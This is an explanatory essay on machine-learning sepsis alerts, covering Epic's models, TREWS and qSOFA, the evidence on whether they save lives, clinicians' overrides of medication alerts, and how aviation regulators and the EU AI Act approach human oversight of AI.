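A train's stopping distance follows from its speed, so engineers could write the TPWS rule as a single division. Doctors have no such formula for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The early signs, such as a fast pulse or a slight fever, also appear in patients with much less serious problems. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) reports that US hospitals admit about 1.7 million adults for sepsis each year, and links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. Hundreds of hospitals now use alerts based on machine learning, in which a program derives the alerting rule from past patients' records.

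### Adding up weak signs

qSOFA, a fixed rule, gives a patient one point each for fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion, and signals danger at two points. Anyone can check it at the bedside, but a patient whose readings are all slightly abnormal may score zero.

A trained model can add up small pieces of evidence. Epic, a company whose software holds the medical records of many US hospitals, based the first version of its sepsis model on logistic regression:

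chance of sepsis = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Each x is a fact about the patient, and each b is a weight set by training. In an invented example, b₀ is −4, which gives a patient with no abnormal signs a 1.8% chance of sepsis. If a slightly fast pulse, a slight fever and a slightly raised white cell count each add 0.8, any one of them raises the chance only to about 4%, but all three raise it to 17%.

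Epic's second version, released in November 2022, uses a long series of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. Trees can capture combinations, such as a blood pressure that is worrying only after surgery. But hundreds of trees are harder for a doctor to follow than a rule that only requires counting to two. A screen can list the readings that raised the score most, but the list won't show whether the model gave them sensible weights.

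The weights also reflect the patients and practices of the hospitals that supplied the records. If another hospital treats sicker patients or orders blood tests later, the same score can mean a different risk. This can also happen within one hospital as its practices change.

### The first Epic model

Researchers usually measure such models by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

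Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the threshold examined, the model flagged 18% of all stays but caught only 33% of the sepsis cases. Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one who developed sepsis at some point. If they had reassessed a patient every time the score was over the threshold, they would have needed 109 assessments for each case that developed in the next four hours.

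Epic replied that a higher threshold, with fewer false positives, would suit doctors and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. But a higher threshold would also have missed more cases, and the model was already missing two-thirds of them. Epic and the University of Michigan researchers also disagreed about which patients had sepsis. Epic had used billing codes, which one of the researchers called imprecise in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the model's AUC elsewhere ranged from 0.47 to 0.83.

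One likely reason for the poor results is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) cites an evaluation in which accuracy was 87% overall, 63% before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53%, which is close to guessing, before anyone ordered a blood culture. Air traffic controllers also get conflict alerts after they have acted, but in the sepsis case the doctor's own action helped to set off the alert.

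### The second version

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems after the systems switched to version 2 of the model. Each system had first tuned the model on its own past patients. For comparison, the researchers set each threshold to catch 60% of the sepsis cases they analysed.

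| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case developing within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Median lead over clinicians, when the model was right | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

Version 2 was better than version 1 at every site. Version 1, which ran silently alongside it, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7–14% of the patients it would have flagged had sepsis. Version 2 was nearly as accurate when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, so its predictions seem to add to what clinicians already know.

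A hospital can't assume another's alert threshold will work for its own patients. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The model did worse in the two specialist centres, where patients were more complicated and more of them developed sepsis after admission.

The 60% also excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour but had no blood count by then, because Version 2 gives no reliable score in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan, so the model caught only about 42% of the total.

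Staff would still face 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours cut the total substantially but did not make the remaining alerts more accurate. The study did not measure whether fewer patients died. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using version 1.

### Prompt confirmation and survival

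The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins, asks clinicians to confirm or dismiss each alert. At clinicians' request, the version described in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* waited for a sign of organ damage before alerting, which shortened the lead time somewhat. It caught 82% of sepsis cases. Staff evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of those. At one health system using Epic's model, staff acknowledged only 13% of alerts in 2023.

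The 2022 TREWS outcome study monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 systematic review, reports that the study's main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the others (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1).

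The study compared patients whose alerts got different responses, rather than patients with and without the alert. Prompt confirmation is more likely when sepsis is obvious or the ward is quiet, and either could improve a patient's chances anyway.

Suppose an alert does nothing, and there are 100 obvious cases with 10% mortality and 100 puzzling cases with 20%. Clinicians promptly confirm 80 of the obvious cases and 40 of the puzzling ones. Mortality is then 16 in 120, or 13.3%, in the confirmed group and 14 in 80, or 17.5%, in the rest. The useless alert appears to have reduced mortality by 4.2 points. Adjusting for severity reduces this bias, but medical records don't capture everything that made a case puzzling.

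### Do fewer patients die?

Many studies of sepsis alerts don't test whether machine learning makes the alerts more useful. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) found that only three of 11 studies of machine-learning alerts measured patient outcomes.

The pooled results look encouraging, but much of the research only compares a hospital's results with its own earlier results. A review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) found 36 such studies with no separate comparison group. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) combined 18 studies and found 19% lower mortality with alerts, whether or not they used machine learning. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care* (2022) found signs that machine-learning alerts did better than alerts based on fixed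 rules.

Sepsis care has been improving for other reasons, which can make an alert look better than it is. *Digital innovation in healthcare* (2025) analysed records of 718,000 patients in four English hospital groups. Mortality fell in every group after it made its change, but after adjustment for existing trends, the fall was significant in only two of the three groups that had introduced a screening tool.

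An alert can also change who counts as having sepsis. Suppose 15 of 100 diagnosed patients die, and an alert leads doctors to diagnose 20 more with mild infections who would all have recovered anyway. Mortality drops from 15% to 12.5%, even though the alert saved no one. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* reports a before-and-after study of a learned alert in emergency care in which sepsis mortality fell by 1.9 points, and extra diagnoses of this kind could have inflated that result. Alerts don't always lead to more diagnoses, though. The proportion of patients diagnosed with sepsis stayed steady at the four health systems that switched to Epic's version 2.

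*Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2026) describes a staggered rollout in Korean hospitals and reports separately on 8,336 admissions with sepsis. Mortality in this group was 9.8% without the alerts and 6.7% with them, a 22% reduction after adjustment. The result is puzzling because, if the alerts saved these patients, they should have been treated sooner, and the evidence for that is weak. Doctors stepped up antibiotics 2.6 hours earlier on average for patients with alerts, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true effect could have been a delay.

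Randomised trials avoid most of these problems, but those of learned alerts have been small. The 2026 systematic review describes two:

| Trial | Patients with sepsis | Antibiotics | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| One US emergency department | 598 | Median wait fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours | Median days alive and out of hospital, of 28, rose from 22.5 to 24.1 |
| One Thai hospital | 574 | Share treated within an hour rose from 60% to 68% | Median wait fell only from 50 to 46 minutes |

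Both trials provide evidence that learned alerts speed up treatment, but neither shows that they reduce deaths. The US trial used Epic's first model, which performed poorly in Michigan. Its alerts also went to a pharmacist, who could speed up delivery of the antibiotics. A mediocre prediction sent to someone who can act on it may be more useful than a better one that is only displayed on a screen.

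The strongest trial evidence that alerts reduce deaths is for a fixed rule. In a trial published in 2024, Arabi and colleagues switched on a qSOFA alert, in random order, across 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. Among about 60,000 patients, the alert reduced deaths in hospital within 90 days by 15%. The trial didn't include a machine-learning alert, so we don't know whether a better predictor would have saved more people.

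### Alerts that doctors override

Hospitals have much longer experience with medication alerts, which mostly follow fixed rules, such as a list of drugs that interact. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. In a 2018 study of alerts for hospital inpatients, Nanji and colleagues judged about 60% of the overrides appropriate.

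Tailoring alerts to the patient did not make doctors more likely to follow them in a 2013 trial by Duke and colleagues with 1,029 doctors. The alerts warned about drug combinations that can raise potassium to dangerous levels, and half the doctors also saw the patient's latest potassium and kidney results in the alert. Those doctors followed 15.3% of alerts for high-risk patients, while the other doctors followed 16.8%.

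In a trial published in 2010, Strom and colleagues tested an alert that made it very hard to prescribe warfarin, a blood thinner, together with a particular antibiotic. Doctors gave up the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with 14% under the usual procedure. The researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

Removing unimportant alerts worked better. In nine Dutch intensive care units, Bakker and colleagues (2024) limited the alerts to drug interactions that are dangerous in intensive care. Patients then received 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations, though it is less certain whether this reduced actual harm.

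In the Dutch trial, experts chose which alerts to keep. A model could choose for each patient by predicting which alerts doctors will override, and hospitals have plenty of records to train it on. But if about 40% of overrides are mistakes, the model will learn to hide some of the alerts that doctors most need. It should instead learn from patient outcomes or from expert review of the overrides.

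### What aviation regulators propose

There is less evidence about learned alerts from aviation than from hospitals, and aviation regulators are writing rules before such systems become common. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems by how much they leave to people. In EASA's 2026 summary for Asian and Pacific regulators, Level 1 systems help people gather information, analyse it or decide. Level 2 systems decide or act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems do so with little or no human involvement at the time.

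In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed standards for trustworthy AI. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency on the main limits. A certified system may not keep learning while in use, so developers must train each update offline and document the change. Training data must represent the conditions in which the system will work, and organisations must monitor its performance in service. EASA would also limit how safety-critical the first systems can be.

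The sepsis models show why these requirements make sense. A hospital that monitored its own results could have discovered that the first Epic model performed badly there, but monitoring accuracy doesn't show whether people make better decisions with the system.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers and that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical work. The demand for human-only decisions is stricter than current practice with conventional software, since crews have to follow TCAS commands in nearly all circumstances. The objection to black boxes is easier to defend, because a crew with seconds to act relies on engineers having checked the system beforehand.

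EASA's standards are still proposals. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to each area of aviation. In June 2026, EASA published draft guidance that extends to Level 3, with comments due by 12 August.

The FAA has so far relied on existing rules and case-by-case agreements with manufacturers. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) covers aircraft but not controllers' equipment. It separates "learned" systems, which are fixed before use, from "learning" systems, which keep changing. The FAA expects its current regulations to be adequate for learned systems, but not its detailed methods for checking software. Engineers normally trace each part of a program to a requirement, and they can't do that for the thousands of weights in a neural network. The roadmap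 proposes stress-testing systems extensively and starting with low-risk uses.

The paper also cites ACAS X as an existing use of machine learning, though ACAS X fits only a broad definition of the term. Engineers chose the assumptions behind its commands, so they can check those assumptions in a way they can't with a network trained only on examples.

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US government report, describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), aimed to publish a development standard in June 2026.

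There is little evidence from working operators. The professional pilots in the diversion experiment used a hand-tuned formula, and the control-room experiment with an AI-based aid recruited mostly students. Neither experiment can show how experienced crews or controllers would respond to a machine-learned alert after months of use.

### Article 14 and human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, spot malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system safely.

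None of these obligations apply yet, because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The second date covers medical devices, including sepsis alerts that count as devices. For aviation, Article 108 of the Act instead brings the requirements in through aviation safety law, and EASA drafted its standards for this purpose.

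An override button is the easiest part of Article 14 to provide, but it does little to guarantee good decisions. Doctors override most medication alerts and are often wrong to do so. Learning about automation bias helps with only some errors. In Skitka's experiment, students who had learned about it followed fewer wrong instructions but missed just as many events that the aid didn't flag. Regulators would get better evidence of effective oversight by requiring developers to test how often users catch the system's mistakes, including dangers it fails to flag.

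### Testing the prediction and the response separately

A useful trial would compare a learned sepsis alert with qSOFA, since a fixed rule already has good evidence behind it. Every hospital would run both systems in the background, and researchers would randomly assign which one alerted the staff. They would set the thresholds so that both systems produced the same number of alerts per day, and give every hospital the same response team. Any difference in deaths would then come from the quality or timing of the predictions.

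Researchers comparing two sepsis alert systems should count deaths among all patients whom either system flags, whether or not a doctor diagnoses sepsis. Otherwise, an alert could look effective just because it led doctors to diagnose more mild cases. Researchers should also count antibiotics given to patients without an infection, and deaths among patients whom neither system flagged, in case the alerts draw staff away from them.

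If 5% of flagged patients normally die, a trial would need about 28,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 4.5%. Randomising whole hospitals could double that number or more, because patients in the same hospital have similar outcomes. The four health systems in the 2026 study would have flagged roughly 22,000 patients in total, so the trial would need a larger network. Several hundred hospitals already run the software, however.

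In half the hospitals in each group, the alert could also go to a pharmacist, as in the US trial. If adding the pharmacist reduced deaths more than switching from qSOFA to the learned model did, hospitals should pay for pharmacists before buying a better model.
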